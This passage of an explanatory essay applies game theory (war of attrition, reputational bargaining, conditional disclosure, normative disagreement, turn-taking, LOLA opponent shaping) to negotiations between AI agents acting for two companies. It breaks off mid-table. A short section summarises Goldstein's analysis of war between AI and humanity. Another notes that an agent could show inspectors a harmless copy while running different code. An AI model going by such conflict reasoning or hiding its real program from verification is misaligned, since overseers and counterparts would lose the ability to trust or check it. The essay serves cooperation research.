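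Two AI agents could hand the draw to software that carries out the result automatically. The drone maker would then have to trust that the sensor maker can't override the software after seeing the result.

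## Delay and private information: the war of attrition

In Chicken, battle of the sexes, the demand game and the ultimatum game, players who fail to agree can't try again. But two companies that fail to agree on Monday can usually talk again on Tuesday. They have lost only a day's income from the product, and neither knows how many days of lost income the other can afford.

The war of attrition is the standard game for this kind of dispute. Two players compete for a prize, and both incur losses until one quits and cedes it to the other. In the contract case, the prize is the difference of 4 between the larger and smaller shares. The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the game to study contests between animals. Fearon notes that it also tends to fit data on labour strikes better than models in which the two sides trade a smooth series of offers.

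At every moment of a war of attrition, the two agents play something like Chicken. If one yields, the other gets the larger share. If both insist, they lose a little and face the same choice again. Chicken's two equilibria without randomising also carry over. If the drone maker's agent is sure that the other will never quit, it does best to accept 3 immediately, and the sensor maker's agent then loses nothing by planning to hold out forever. In other equilibria, both hold out for a time, and neither knows when the other will stop.

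The war of attrition differs from Chicken and brinkmanship mainly in how the loss occurs. In Chicken, a crash causes the whole loss at once, and in brinkmanship each step raises the chance of a crash. In a war of attrition, the loss grows gradually, and either agent can end the conflict at any time.

### Holding out first, enforcing later

In Fearon's 1998 model of treaty-making, a war of attrition comes before a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two states first hold out for different deals. When one quits, the other's deal takes effect, and from then on each state must decide whether to keep to it or cheat. The two companies can stand in for the states if their product brings in 10 every year instead of once. In the model, the whole yearly gain is 1, so a share of 7 becomes 0.7.

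| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| x | Sensor maker's yearly share under the contract it prefers (the drone maker gets 1 − x) | 0.7 |
| y | Sensor maker's yearly share under the contract the drone maker prefers | 0.3 |
| c1, c2 | What the sensor maker and the drone maker each lose per year without cooperation | 0.2 each |
| r | Discount rate: how fast future income loses value to the companies | 0.1 or 0.01 a year |
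| a | Yearly payoff from cheating while the other company keeps the contract (above 1) | 1.5 |
| b | Yearly loss to the company that keeps the contract while the other cheats (above a) | 2 |
| Δ | Time before a company can detect cheating and respond | varies |

A low r means that the companies care a lot about the future. Once a contract is in force, a cheat earns a until the other company notices. After that neither cooperates again, and each loses c1 or c2 a year. (Fearon chose this harsh punishment for convenience, and the main results don't depend on it.)

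If both contracts are enforceable and the companies don't settle immediately, each must concede at a constant rate. This means that a company that hasn't yet quit is always equally likely to quit in the next instant. The rates are

sensor maker: r(1 − x + c2)/(x − y)

drone maker: r(y + c1)/(x − y).

With r at 0.1, both rates come to 0.1 × 0.5/0.4 = 0.125, or roughly a one-in-eight chance of conceding in any year.

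Neither side gains by changing its plan. While the sensor maker's agent waits, it forgoes the 0.3 a year it could have by conceding and also loses 0.2, so it loses 0.5 a year in total by waiting. If the drone maker's agent concedes, the sensor maker's agent wins an extra 0.4 a year forever, which is worth 0.4/0.1 = 4 today. The drone maker's agent concedes at a rate of 0.125 a year, so the expected gain from waiting is 0.125 × 4 = 0.5 a year, which equals the loss. Conceding now, next month or in ten years therefore has the same expected value, and no other plan does better. The calculation is the same for the drone maker's agent.

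The standoff ends when either side concedes, so the rate at which it ends is the sum of the two rates. The expected delay is 1 divided by that sum:

(x − y)/(r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)]).

Here that is 0.4/(0.1 × 1) = 4 years. If r falls to 0.01, it is 40 years.

Since each agent is indifferent between waiting and quitting, it can expect no more than it would get by conceding on the first day. Each company can expect the equivalent of 3 a year, so together they waste 40% of what the product could have earned.

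Oddly, each company's rate of concession depends on the other's loss, not its own. If the drone maker's loss, c2, doubles to 0.4, the sensor maker's rate rises to 0.175. The sensor maker then becomes more likely to give in than the drone maker (58% of the time), even though the drone maker is under more pressure. Chicken's mixed equilibrium had the same fault, where a better fallback left the sensor maker worse off. This happens because each side's behaviour in both games has to keep the other indifferent, and adding time doesn't change that.

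### Patience makes deals easier to keep and harder to reach

A company whose share under the contract is z, and whose yearly loss without cooperation is c, will keep the contract if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the company that gets only 0.3, the right-hand side is ln(1.7/1.2), or about 0.35. With r at 0.1, this company keeps the contract as long as cheating would come to light within three and a half years. With r at 0.01, it keeps the contract even if cheating would go unnoticed for almost 35 years. Caring more about the future therefore makes the contract much easier to enforce, but it also stretches the expected standoff from 4 years to 40.

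The standoff lasts longer because the larger share is worth more over a long future, and because conceding today is hardly better than conceding next year. Scholars of cooperation had mostly seen a long future as helpful, since it makes the threat of retaliation effective. Fearon found that a long future can also encourage states to hold out.

The result is about how long the standoff lasts, though, not how much value the companies lose. Each company expects the equivalent of 3 a year whether r is 0.1 or 0.01, so by its own valuation the longer standoff leaves it no worse off. The extra delay mostly hurts other people, such as customers who wanted the product sooner.

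Enforcement can also decide who wins. Suppose the sensor maker loses nothing without a deal, and rΔ is 0.3. It wouldn't keep a contract that gave it only 0.3, because its limit on rΔ is ln(1.5/1.2), about 0.22. The drone maker would keep a contract that gave it 0.3, because its limit is still 0.35. Only the sensor maker's favourite contract is enforceable, so the drone maker gains nothing by holding out and concedes immediately.

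Neither payoff table shows the effect of patience, because making the future ten times as valuable multiplies every payoff by ten and doesn't change how often each agent insists (40% of the time in Chicken and 70% in battle of the sexes). An analyst could replace the 0 for mutual insistence with the value of a continuing standoff, which depends on r, but she would first have to solve the war of attrition to find that value.

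Standoffs should end sooner when the future is short. Suppose the product will sell for only one year, so the prize shrinks each day the talks continue. With the same yearly figures and no discounting, the average standoff lasts about three and a half months, compared with almost three years for a product that sells for ten years.

Fearon's historical cases fit this pattern. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the US negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement would bind the parties for a long time, often last for years, but governments quickly agree to short-lived measures such as joint intervention in currency markets. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that the bargaining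 power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out in a war of attrition.

These cases are suggestive at best, however. Governments' discount rates are hard to measure, and Fearon grants that a handful of cases can't isolate their effect. Civil wars may also last because neither side trusts the other to share power afterwards.

Trained agents would allow a better test, because developers set the discount factor in many training methods. Making an agent more patient so that it values keeping its contracts may also make it hold out longer for a better contract.

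### When neither side knows what waiting costs the other

So far, each company has known exactly what the standoff costs the other. Now suppose that each loses between 1 and 5 million a year, with every amount in that range equally likely, and that each company knows only its own figure.

Each side then has reason to exaggerate its resolve, because an opponent will give in sooner to a company that seems able to wait for years. Messages therefore reveal little, just as the drone maker couldn't prove that it needed 4 by announcing it. But a company that loses 5 a year by waiting has more reason to give in than one that loses 1, so a long wait is evidence that a company's losses are small.

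Fearon solves a version of this problem, and the solution carries over to the contract case. Write c for a company's yearly loss in millions, and k for (3 + c)/4, which is its yearly cost of waiting divided by the 4 a year at stake. In equilibrium, its agent holds out for

(1/r) × ln[k/(2(k − 1))] years.

| Yearly loss without a deal | How long the agent holds out (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 5 | Concedes immediately |
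| 4 | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 4.1 years |
| 2 | 9.2 years |
| 1 | Never concedes |

If neither agent has conceded after 4.1 years, each can infer that the other company loses less than 3 a year. The company that loses less always wins, which agrees with Krasner's view that relative power decides distributional conflicts. More pressure on one side no longer makes the other more likely to concede, as it oddly did in the earlier version.

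The average standoff in this version lasts (1 − ln 2)/r, or about three years when r is 0.1. Fearon's article gives (ln 8 − 1)/r, but that is the average time at which the tougher side would have quit, and the talks end when the weaker side quits. Both figures are proportional to 1/r, so greater patience still means longer standoffs.

A two-by-two game can include private costs, as Baliga and Sjöström's model of disputed territory does. But when each side chooses only once, neither can learn from how long the other has held out.

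### A small chance of a stubborn opponent

In all these standoffs, the agents can choose between only two contracts. The best-known model of alternating offers, by Ariel Rubinstein, predicts that agents who can propose any split and know each other's losses would agree immediately, however patient they were. The long delays might therefore come from the assumption that nobody can offer 5.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, showed that standoffs can occur even when the players can offer any split. In their model, each side thinks there is some chance that the other is stubborn, always demanding a fixed share and refusing anything less. A flexible agent can gain by imitating a stubborn one. Proposing a compromise reveals that it is flexible, while its opponent may still be stubborn and has every reason to keep insisting. Levin (2006) writes in lecture notes of the same title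 that revealing this basically means admitting defeat.

Each agent therefore either repeats its opening demand or gives in completely, and open bargaining becomes a war of attrition. This happens regardless of who makes offers and when, as long as both sides can make them often.

The chance that an agent is stubborn also leaves only one equilibrium in the standoff that follows the opening demands. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, explain it as a race to build a reputation for stubbornness. The longer an agent holds out, the more likely its opponent thinks it is to be stubborn, until the opponent is certain and gives up. In equilibrium, both agents' reputations must reach certainty at the same moment. If one agent's reputation would get there later, that agent has to concede at the very start with some probability. When it doesn't concede, its reputation jumps enough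 for both to reach certainty together.

The size of the demands affects who wins this race. In one example, two agents divide a single surplus of 10, both discount at 10% a year, and each has a 1% chance of being stubborn. If both demand 7, the race is a tie, and each flexible agent can expect only 3.

If the sensor maker's agent demands 5 instead, the drone maker's agent delays getting 5 by holding out, while the sensor maker's agent delays getting only 3. To keep the drone maker's agent willing to wait, the sensor maker's agent must concede at a rate of 0.25 a year, compared with 0.15 for the other. Each year it holds out is therefore stronger evidence that it is stubborn. It would win the race to be believed stubborn, so the drone maker's agent concedes at the start with 84% probability. The sensor maker can expect about 4.7 and the drone maker 5.

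A moderate demand therefore strengthens a side's bargaining position, and both sides do better than when both demanded 7. An analyst using either payoff table would miss this, because both tables omit the option to demand 5.

If stubborn agents are very rare, and some of them make moderate demands, the delay almost disappears and the division depends on patience. An agent with a discount rate of 5% gets about 6.7 of the 10, twice as much as an opponent with a rate of 10%. Unlike the symmetric tables, this model gives a reason why one side should get more. It also limits what one can conclude from Fearon's model, because two sides that both became ten times as patient would still agree almost immediately in this case. Patience lengthens the standoff only if stubborn agents are more common or the parties can't propose a moderate split.

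An agent also does better if it is more likely to be stuck with its demand. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a variant by the economist Shinsuke Kambe in which each player chooses a demand and may then be unable to back down. Suppose the chance of this is 10% for the sensor maker's agent and 1% for the drone maker's. If they are equally patient, they agree immediately, and the sensor maker gets about 6.7. This gives developers a reason to build somewhat inflexible agents, as long as the other side knows they are inflexible.

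In a laboratory experiment by Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), *Bargaining and reputation*, volunteers playing Abreu and Gul's game followed the theory only roughly. They imitated stubborn types, as it predicts, but made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than it predicts.

A reputation for stubbornness is worth more to someone with several disputes at once. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar, 2026) gives the example of a company that negotiates with several unions. If the company publicly gives in to one union, it can no longer convince the others that it is tough. An AI model that negotiates for thousands of customers could be in a similar position, since a concession by one copy may reveal how the rest will behave.

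### When capabilities are hard to measure

The parties may also disagree about what would happen if talks broke down. Goldstein's analysis of war between AI and humanity starts from a disagreement over who would win. Suppose two sides dispute 10 and a fight would destroy 2. If one thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the remaining 8 and the other thinks it has a 60% chance, they expect 5.6 and 4.8 from fighting. These add up to 10.4, so no division of the 10 will satisfy both.

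Goldstein expects such errors because AI is hard to measure. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a conflict, and there are no earlier wars between AI and people to learn from. AI systems also find their own strategies in training, and may behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Bluffing may also have more effect on an opponent that starts with little idea of the truth.

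Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone doesn't cause a fight, because two sides that are equally unsure may still agree on the odds. Goldstein expects disagreement for two further reasons: AI systems and people may analyse the same evidence differently, and people may be overconfident because they think of AI as a docile tool. Both reasons seem weaker for a dispute between two AI systems, particularly if the systems learned from similar data.

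However, an agent's willingness to hold out is still hard to measure. If training made the drone maker's agent stubborn in a way that no test has revealed, even the maker may not know how long the agent would hold out.

### Revealing information on conditions

Waiting is a wasteful way to prove resolve if a party can show the facts instead. A drone maker that really needs 4 could open its accounts to the sensor maker's agent. If companies in that position usually did so, the sensor maker could take a refusal as a sign that the drone maker would accept 3. Economists call this unravelling, because in the end a party can't hide its position by staying silent.

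But the accounts might also list customers that the sensor maker could poach. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study a military version of this problem. A country with a strong army could avoid a war by letting its rival's inspectors see that strength, but they would also find a weak point that the rival could attack. If the country therefore refuses inspection and the rival thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the rival offers too little and the two go to war.

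DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making the disclosure conditional. Each player chooses a device, such as a computer program, that responds to the other player's device. The drone maker's program could open the accounts only to a program that will leave its customers alone and sign a contract that gives it 4. If it faced any other program, it would reveal nothing and do whatever left the other company worst off.

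They prove that such devices can sustain any efficient outcome in equilibrium if every player gets at least what it could secure while the others punished it and withheld their private information. The proof needs strong assumptions. Players must be able to prove their private information but unable to fake it, and their devices must be able to make both disclosures and actions depend on the other devices. The players must also share a random signal, like the coin toss in Chicken, and start with the same odds about each other's private information. The players don't need a trusted third party to enforce the deal.

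Two programs that each wait for the other's decision might run forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program avoids this by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability ε, using a shared signal so that all copies do so together. A cheat can exploit this to gain at most u[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1], where u is the highest payoff that any player could get. If u is 7 and ε is 1%, that is about 0.14.

A harder problem is knowing whether the inspected program is the one that will act. A company could hand over a harmless copy and run something else. Even an accurate copy might reveal the private information it was supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for the strategy from the code that holds the private information. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if either tries to pass on something it shouldn't.

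Both ideas work best for programs that people can read. A neural network's commitments, if it has any, lie somewhere among its numerical weights, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents from separate developers could understand each other's commitments without deliberate coordination. When they wrote, neither AI systems nor human institutions could meet the conditions of their proof, which they present as an ideal to aim for.

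Even with perfect inspection, the two companies would still have to choose an outcome, because the proof shows only that many are possible. Suppose both companies would accept 3 and both know it. If one program cooperates only on the 7 to 3 contract and the other only on the 3 to 7 contract, each will punish the other even though neither company has private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that developers would have to coordinate on a target outcome or make their programs flexible about which targets they accept. Without private information, the remaining conflict looks a lot like battle of the sexes.

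## Equal positions and single encounters

Even when nobody has private information, the two companies' developers must decide which outcome their agents should aim for. Chicken and battle of the sexes can make that decision look too easy, because both tables put the companies in identical positions. The agents also meet only once in these games, which can make agreement look harder than it is.

### A fair toss between equals

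In a symmetric game, any reason one company gives for getting the 7 also applies to the other, so the obvious compromise is the shared coin toss, worth 5 to each.

Stastny and colleagues make this precise with welfare functions, formulas that rate an outcome by combining the players' payoffs. A welfare function is impartial if swapping the two players' payoffs leaves the rating unchanged. Three common ones use the total, the smaller payoff, and the product of the payoffs (as in the Nash bargaining solution). Either contract has a total of 10, a smaller payoff of 3 and a product of 21. With the coin toss the total is still 10, but the smaller expected payoff rises to 5 and the product to 25. Stastny and colleagues conclude that every impartial welfare function recommends the toss. (A formula that rewarded inequality would be an exception, though few people would defend one.)

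Developers still have to build agents that use the coin. LOLA, the opponent-shaping method of Foerster and colleagues, has no step for using one, and Stastny and colleagues expect that an unmodified LOLA would fail even in the symmetric game.

Without a coin, being alike can make players do worse. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same language model play single rounds of several games without communicating. On their scale, 1 is the best joint outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the worst equilibrium that treats both players alike. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly all the games. Several of the 11 smaller open models scored far below 0 in battle of the sexes, including −0.88 for a small version of Gemma 4. Sinishaw and colleagues think identical copies tend to make the same choice, which fails when one has to insist and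 the other has to yield.

### Labels in place of a coin

People who can't communicate often coordinate on whatever stands out to both of them. Schelling called such an option a focal point. If one of the two contracts were labelled "standard terms", both agents might sign it for that reason alone.

Labels work much less well when interests conflict. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that people often coordinated on a conspicuous label when both options paid the same, but even tiny differences in payoffs made the label much less effective.

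When payoffs become unequal, one player gets less than the other, and the players also want different outcomes. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated these two changes in *The pizza night game* (2020). They showed 200 people an on-screen table with two discs on it. Each person could claim discs without seeing the other player's claims, and if both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In some versions, each player had one disc nearby, which served as the label.

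In the Pizza Night game, one player gets more than the other whichever disc each takes, so the payoffs are unequal but the players have nothing to fight over. The name comes from a couple, one of whom enjoys pizza more, choosing between two equally good pizzerias.

| Game | Success without the label | Success with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 46% | 80% |
| Pizza Night (unequal, no conflict) | 44% | 73% |
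| Battle of the sexes (unequal, with conflict) | 38% | 51% |

Inequality alone did little harm, but when people's interests conflicted, those using the label did barely better than if each had picked a disc at random.

The experiment also tests the mixed equilibrium. When the discs were worth 10 and 11, a player in that equilibrium would claim the better disc 52% of the time, but without the label only 21% of people who claimed a single disc did so. When the discs were worth 4 and 17, the predicted share was 81% and the actual share was 73%. People seem to give way more often than the equilibrium predicts when the discs are worth nearly the same.

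Language models may respond differently. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) used a similar game in which players assign discs on a board, and paired the open model GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of students. The model rarely contested a disc and behaved much like a cooperative player who gives each disc to whoever is closer. But each player lost only 20% of a contested disc's value, a smaller penalty than in the game Isoni and colleagues used. Aharon and colleagues point out that two players who find different options salient may have no focal point in common.

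That can happen even when the players' interests coincide. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested separately developed models on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal which by turning a light on or off. If the second player guesses right, both gain 10, and if not, both lose 10. The first player can also give up 5 to reveal the animal, which secures a score of 5. Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for a dog. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5.

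Hayler and colleagues largely fixed this by giving every model the same written principles of coordination. The models then consistently took the safe 5. The two companies could try the same, but a principle that decides who gets 7 is itself something to bargain over, which wasn't true of cats and dogs.

### When fair standards disagree

The coin toss no longer stands out once the companies' positions differ. Stastny and colleagues use a version of battle of the sexes in which one agreement gives the players 4 and 1 and the other gives them 2 each. Suppose the agreements are two possible contracts between the sensor maker and the drone maker, with payoffs in millions, and that both companies get nothing if talks fail.

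| Outcome | Sensor maker | Drone maker | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contract | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Second contract | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The first contract has the largest total, the second is best for whoever does worse, and the coin toss has the highest product. No biased coin does better on the product. If the coin picks the first contract with probability p, the payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p, and their product is

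(2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p²,

which is largest at p = 0.5.

All three standards are impartial, and a developer could defend any of them to an outsider. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases in which developers have separately trained their agents on inconsistent welfare functions. Neither agent needs to be greedy for the talks to fail. The sensor maker's agent may insist on the first contract because it creates the most value, while the drone maker's agent insists on the second because it is more equal. (It may not be a coincidence that each company finds the principle that pays it more the more convincing one.)

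Unequal positions don't always cause such a dispute. If one agreement gave the two players 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, the first would have the larger total, minimum and product. Stastny and colleagues call the second agreement unreasonable because no impartial welfare function would favour it.

Side payments can also remove the disagreement. If the sensor maker took the first contract and paid the drone maker 1.5, each would have 2.5, which is at least as good as anything in the table by all three standards. So the problem is worst when the gains are not money, or when one side can't compensate the other.

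In the original example, where the companies divide 10 in cash, the standards mostly agree. The remaining dispute is over how to measure gains, such as whether to count a fallback like the sensor maker's other customer.

### Agents trained on different standards

To see whether normative disagreement causes failures in practice, Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them in four repeated games. Two of the games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have only one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent gains 1 from any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the other's coins alone.

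The other two games have several ways to cooperate. In one, the agents repeatedly play the game with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2. The other is an asymmetric Coin Game. The agents can pick up a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and one of them gains more from it. A "disagreement coin" appears at the same time, and only the agent of its colour can take it. The agents' total gain is largest if they always take the cooperation coin. Letting the agent that gains less from it sometimes take a disagreement coin makes the division more equal.

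They used two kinds of learner. The first, LOLA, has no explicit standard of fairness. The second, a relative of tit-for-tat, learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy that it switches to when the partner appears to cheat. Some agents of this second kind maximised the total payoff, and others maximised the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

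Stastny and colleagues scored each pair by whichever standard rated it higher, so they did not have to assume that either was correct. A score of 0 meant failed cooperation, and 1 meant the best possible result.

Separately trained agents generally cooperated in the ordinary Coin Game, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but did worse in the asymmetric version, as in the repeated battle of the sexes. In the asymmetric version, pairs of tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 or 0.95 when they shared a standard. Pairs with different standards scored only 0.12 in one arrangement, but 0.92 when the two agents swapped standards.

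This gap probably comes from which agent gained more from the cooperation coin. If that agent cares only about the total, it sees its partner's side trips as cheating and punishes them. If it cares about equality, it tolerates side trips, but a partner maximising the total doesn't want to make them. Different standards seem to have been harmful mainly when each agent's standard favoured that agent.

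The results for LOLA in this game are weaker evidence. Nearly all its policies were close to the equal outcome, so Stastny and colleagues had to use the policies slightly nearer to the outcome with the largest total as the opposing group. They also assumed that every agent knew the other's rewards, which real companies would have reason to hide.

### Flexible agents and stubborn ones

A norm-adaptive agent can follow more than one standard. In the version that Stastny and colleagues built, each agent has a list of acceptable standards and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different standard on the list, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits no standard on the list.

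Agents did much better when they accepted more than one standard for dividing gains. In the asymmetric Coin Game, an agent that aimed for equality and a partner that aimed for the highest total scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.69 when the first agent also accepted the total as a standard, and to 0.91 when the partner accepted both standards instead. In the repeated matrix game, agents failed to coordinate only when they had no accepted standard in common.

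However, a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one follows the stubborn one's standard. Suppose that in the original contract case, each company can build either a stubborn agent that signs only its favourite draft or a flexible agent that will sign either. Two stubborn agents get nothing. When a stubborn agent meets a flexible one, the stubborn agent gets 7 and the flexible one gets 3. Two flexible agents settle on each contract half the time, so each expects 5 if we ignore the time they spend searching. These are the payoffs of Chicken, so the developers who decide how flexible to make their agents are playing Chicken even though the agents themselves are playing battle of the sexes.

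Stastny and colleagues show that better engineering can't entirely remove this tradeoff. Suppose each agent follows its half of an equilibrium that gives its owner 7. When the two meet, neither can average more than 3. If the sensor maker's agent got more than that, the sensor maker could gain by switching to this tougher policy in the drone maker's favourite equilibrium, which therefore wouldn't be an equilibrium. An agent that does better against such opponents must be willing to give something up, and others can exploit that willingness.

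The renegotiation described in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* could still help some of these pairs avoid a bad outcome if the agents had compatible ways to choose among the improvements.

Developers may not know which standard their agents follow. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) describes negotiations between language models that researchers had aligned with different ethical frameworks. An agent told to be utilitarian, and so to maximise total welfare, scored lower on one measure of that aim (5.17) than an agent told to be prioritarian, and so to give extra weight to the worse off (5.54). The paper suggests that the unaligned partner in these negotiations already leaned towards prioritarianism. If so, two companies could give their agents different principles and see less disagreement than they expected, or give them the same principle and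 see more.

Some language models also treat unequal situations as if they were equal. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents had different projects and needed different amounts of shared resources, but they asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds. Nearly half of those rounds ended in a suboptimal allocation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made identical requests most often (15.9%) and GPT-5 Mini least often (10.7%). Splitting evenly is a good default in a symmetric game, but here it let the agents avoid asking what each of them needed.

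### Taking turns

If the companies launch a new product every year, they can alternate between the first and second contracts. Each then averages about 5 without a coin flip or side payments, but they still have to agree on who gets the 7 first.

Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, show how two players who can't communicate could settle this in battle of the sexes. Both randomise between insisting and yielding until one insists while the other yields. From then on, each copies what the other did in the previous round, so they alternate. If either breaks the pattern, both go back to randomising as they would in a single meeting, which is worth only 2.1 a round.

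Their formulas carry over to the contract case. Suppose each company values a payoff next round at 90% of the same payoff now. Going first is then worth an average of 5.1 a round and going second 4.9, so the agents have little reason to fight over who goes first. Each agent insists 56% of the time before the first deal, compared with 70% in a single meeting. The first deal matters more if the agents take longer turns, or if whoever wins it keeps the 7 forever.

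| After the first deal | Each insists beforehand | Average round of the first deal | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| They swap every round | 56% | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| They swap every five rounds | 73% | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| The winner keeps the 7 | 93% | 7.8 | 3.0 |

In the last row, the first deal is a war of attrition, and as in Fearon's model, the fight uses up nearly all of the difference between the larger and smaller shares. In one of Lau and Mui's examples, the larger share is four times the smaller, and taking turns raises each player's payoff from 32% to about 81% of the most they could both get.

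Repetition also helps in Chicken, where it can make the even split an equilibrium. If one agent insists, the other can return to random play, which gives each agent 4.2 a round instead of the 5 from the even split. With that threat, the even split holds if each company values next round's payoffs at more than about 71% of this round's.

People often end up taking turns. Luce and Raiffa predicted in 1957 that players would do so after "some preliminary jockeying", and Lau and Mui cite an experiment in which many participants alternated every round in versions of Chicken. Early language models did not take turns in this way. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well in games that rewarded self-interest but poorly in games that required coordination. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language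 Models* (2026), GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round of battle of the sexes. It coordinated better when prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

Qwen 3.5-27B, a newer model, did better in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026). Pairs of copies played battle of the sexes for at least 200 rounds, and every pair was matching actions by the end. Kang then described a particular cooperative pattern in the prompt and told each copy to expect the other to follow it. Copies that chose directly or only predicted the next move never ended up following the pattern, while copies that inferred the other's strategy and simulated future rounds always did. Both players were the same model with the same prompt, so this doesn't show that agents from rival companies would find a pattern on their own.

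They could also choose from many more patterns. Using the first contract three years out of four gives the companies an average of 6 and 4, and other patterns give almost any division between 7 to 3 and 3 to 7. If both companies are patient enough, they can sustain any of these as an equilibrium by threatening to return to random play. Repetition therefore makes compromise possible, but it also creates too many equilibria, as in the demand game.

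Taking turns doesn't settle normative disagreement either. If one contract pays the companies 4 and 1 and the other pays them 2 and 2, alternating gives them an average of 3 and 1.5, the same as the coin toss. An agent trained to maximise the total would still favour the first contract every year, and one trained to help the worse-off company would favour the second.

Two-by-two games can represent normative disagreement, so symmetry is a fault of the usual payoffs rather than of two-by-two games in general. Assuming a single meeting is a more serious limitation. If agents meet repeatedly, an analyst can still model each round as Chicken or battle of the sexes, but the agents are choosing among plans for the whole series, of which there are far more than two.

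## Whether trained agents play brinkmanship in Chicken

Machine-learning papers often introduce Chicken as a model of brinkmanship, but their agents usually play a version in which neither can gradually raise the risk of a crash during a round. Both choose at once, they either crash or don't, and the next round starts afresh. Any brinkmanship would have to take place across rounds, while each agent is still learning from what the other does. This is possible in principle, because an agent that keeps driving straight makes a crash more likely and gives the other a reason to learn to swerve.

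Lu and colleagues trained several kinds of agent on a version of Chicken. If both agents swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, it loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 100. Each pair learned together for 100 steps, and an agent's score was its average payoff over those steps.

### Why a naive learner gives way

By the same calculation as in the contract case, a naive learner in this game learns to go straight more often only if the other agent goes straight less than 1% of the time. Lu and colleagues gave their agents random starting probabilities of going straight, mostly between 10% and 90%. Naive learners therefore begin by learning to swerve, and two of them playing each other average a payoff of about 0.

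Mutual swerving looks like cooperation, but it isn't an equilibrium, because either agent could gain 1 by going straight. The learners keep swerving because training barely changes them after the first step. Training adjusts each agent's log-odds of going straight, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of going straight. If both agents start at p = 50%, the first step moves their log-odds from 0 to −12.25, so each goes straight about five times in a million. Training multiplies each later step by p(1 − p), which is now almost zero, so the agents would need about 200,000 more steps to climb back. The experiment lasted only 100 steps, so the score of 0 is weak evidence about where naive learners would end up with longer training.

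### Why a shaping agent drives straight

Opponent shaping is learning that takes account of how one's own behaviour changes what the other player learns. The best-known method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), from the 2017 paper by Foerster and colleagues. Before each step, a LOLA agent predicts how a naive learner in the other player's position would change its policy. It then adjusts its own policy to increase the reward it would get after that change:

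θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policies, V₁ is the first agent's expected reward, ∇₁ is the rate at which that reward changes with θ₁, and α is the step size. Δθ₂ is the predicted change in the other agent's policy. Without Δθ₂, this would be a naive learner's rule. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the LOLA update also includes the reward the agent can gain by influencing what the other learns.

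Suppose both agents in the contract version of Chicken start by insisting half the time. Insisting is worth 3.5 on average and yielding is worth 4, so a naive learner starts to yield more. A LOLA agent takes into account that the more it insists, the more the other agent will learn to yield. With a step size of 1, the naive learner's log-odds of insisting fall by 0.125, while the LOLA agent's rise by about 0.26.

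If one agent insists every time, a naive learner facing it learns from the early failures to accept 3. A learner that starts out insisting half the time will insist 32% of the time after one step, 20% after two and 13% after three. The stubborn agent's average payoff rises from 3.5 to 4.8, 5.6 and then 6.1, so from the third negotiation on it does better than it would with an even split.

### When two shaping agents meet

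The same behaviour is disastrous when both agents try it. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, a LOLA agent scored 0.94 against a naive learner, which scored −0.97. When two LOLA agents played each other, each scored −85.96. The two agents' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome except a crash, so the scores can be used to estimate roughly how often each pair crashed. The table includes M-FOS, a more far-sighted shaping method that Lu and colleagues introduced.

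| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | 0.00 | 0.00 | almost none |
| LOLA | Naive learner | 0.94 | −0.97 | 0.02% |
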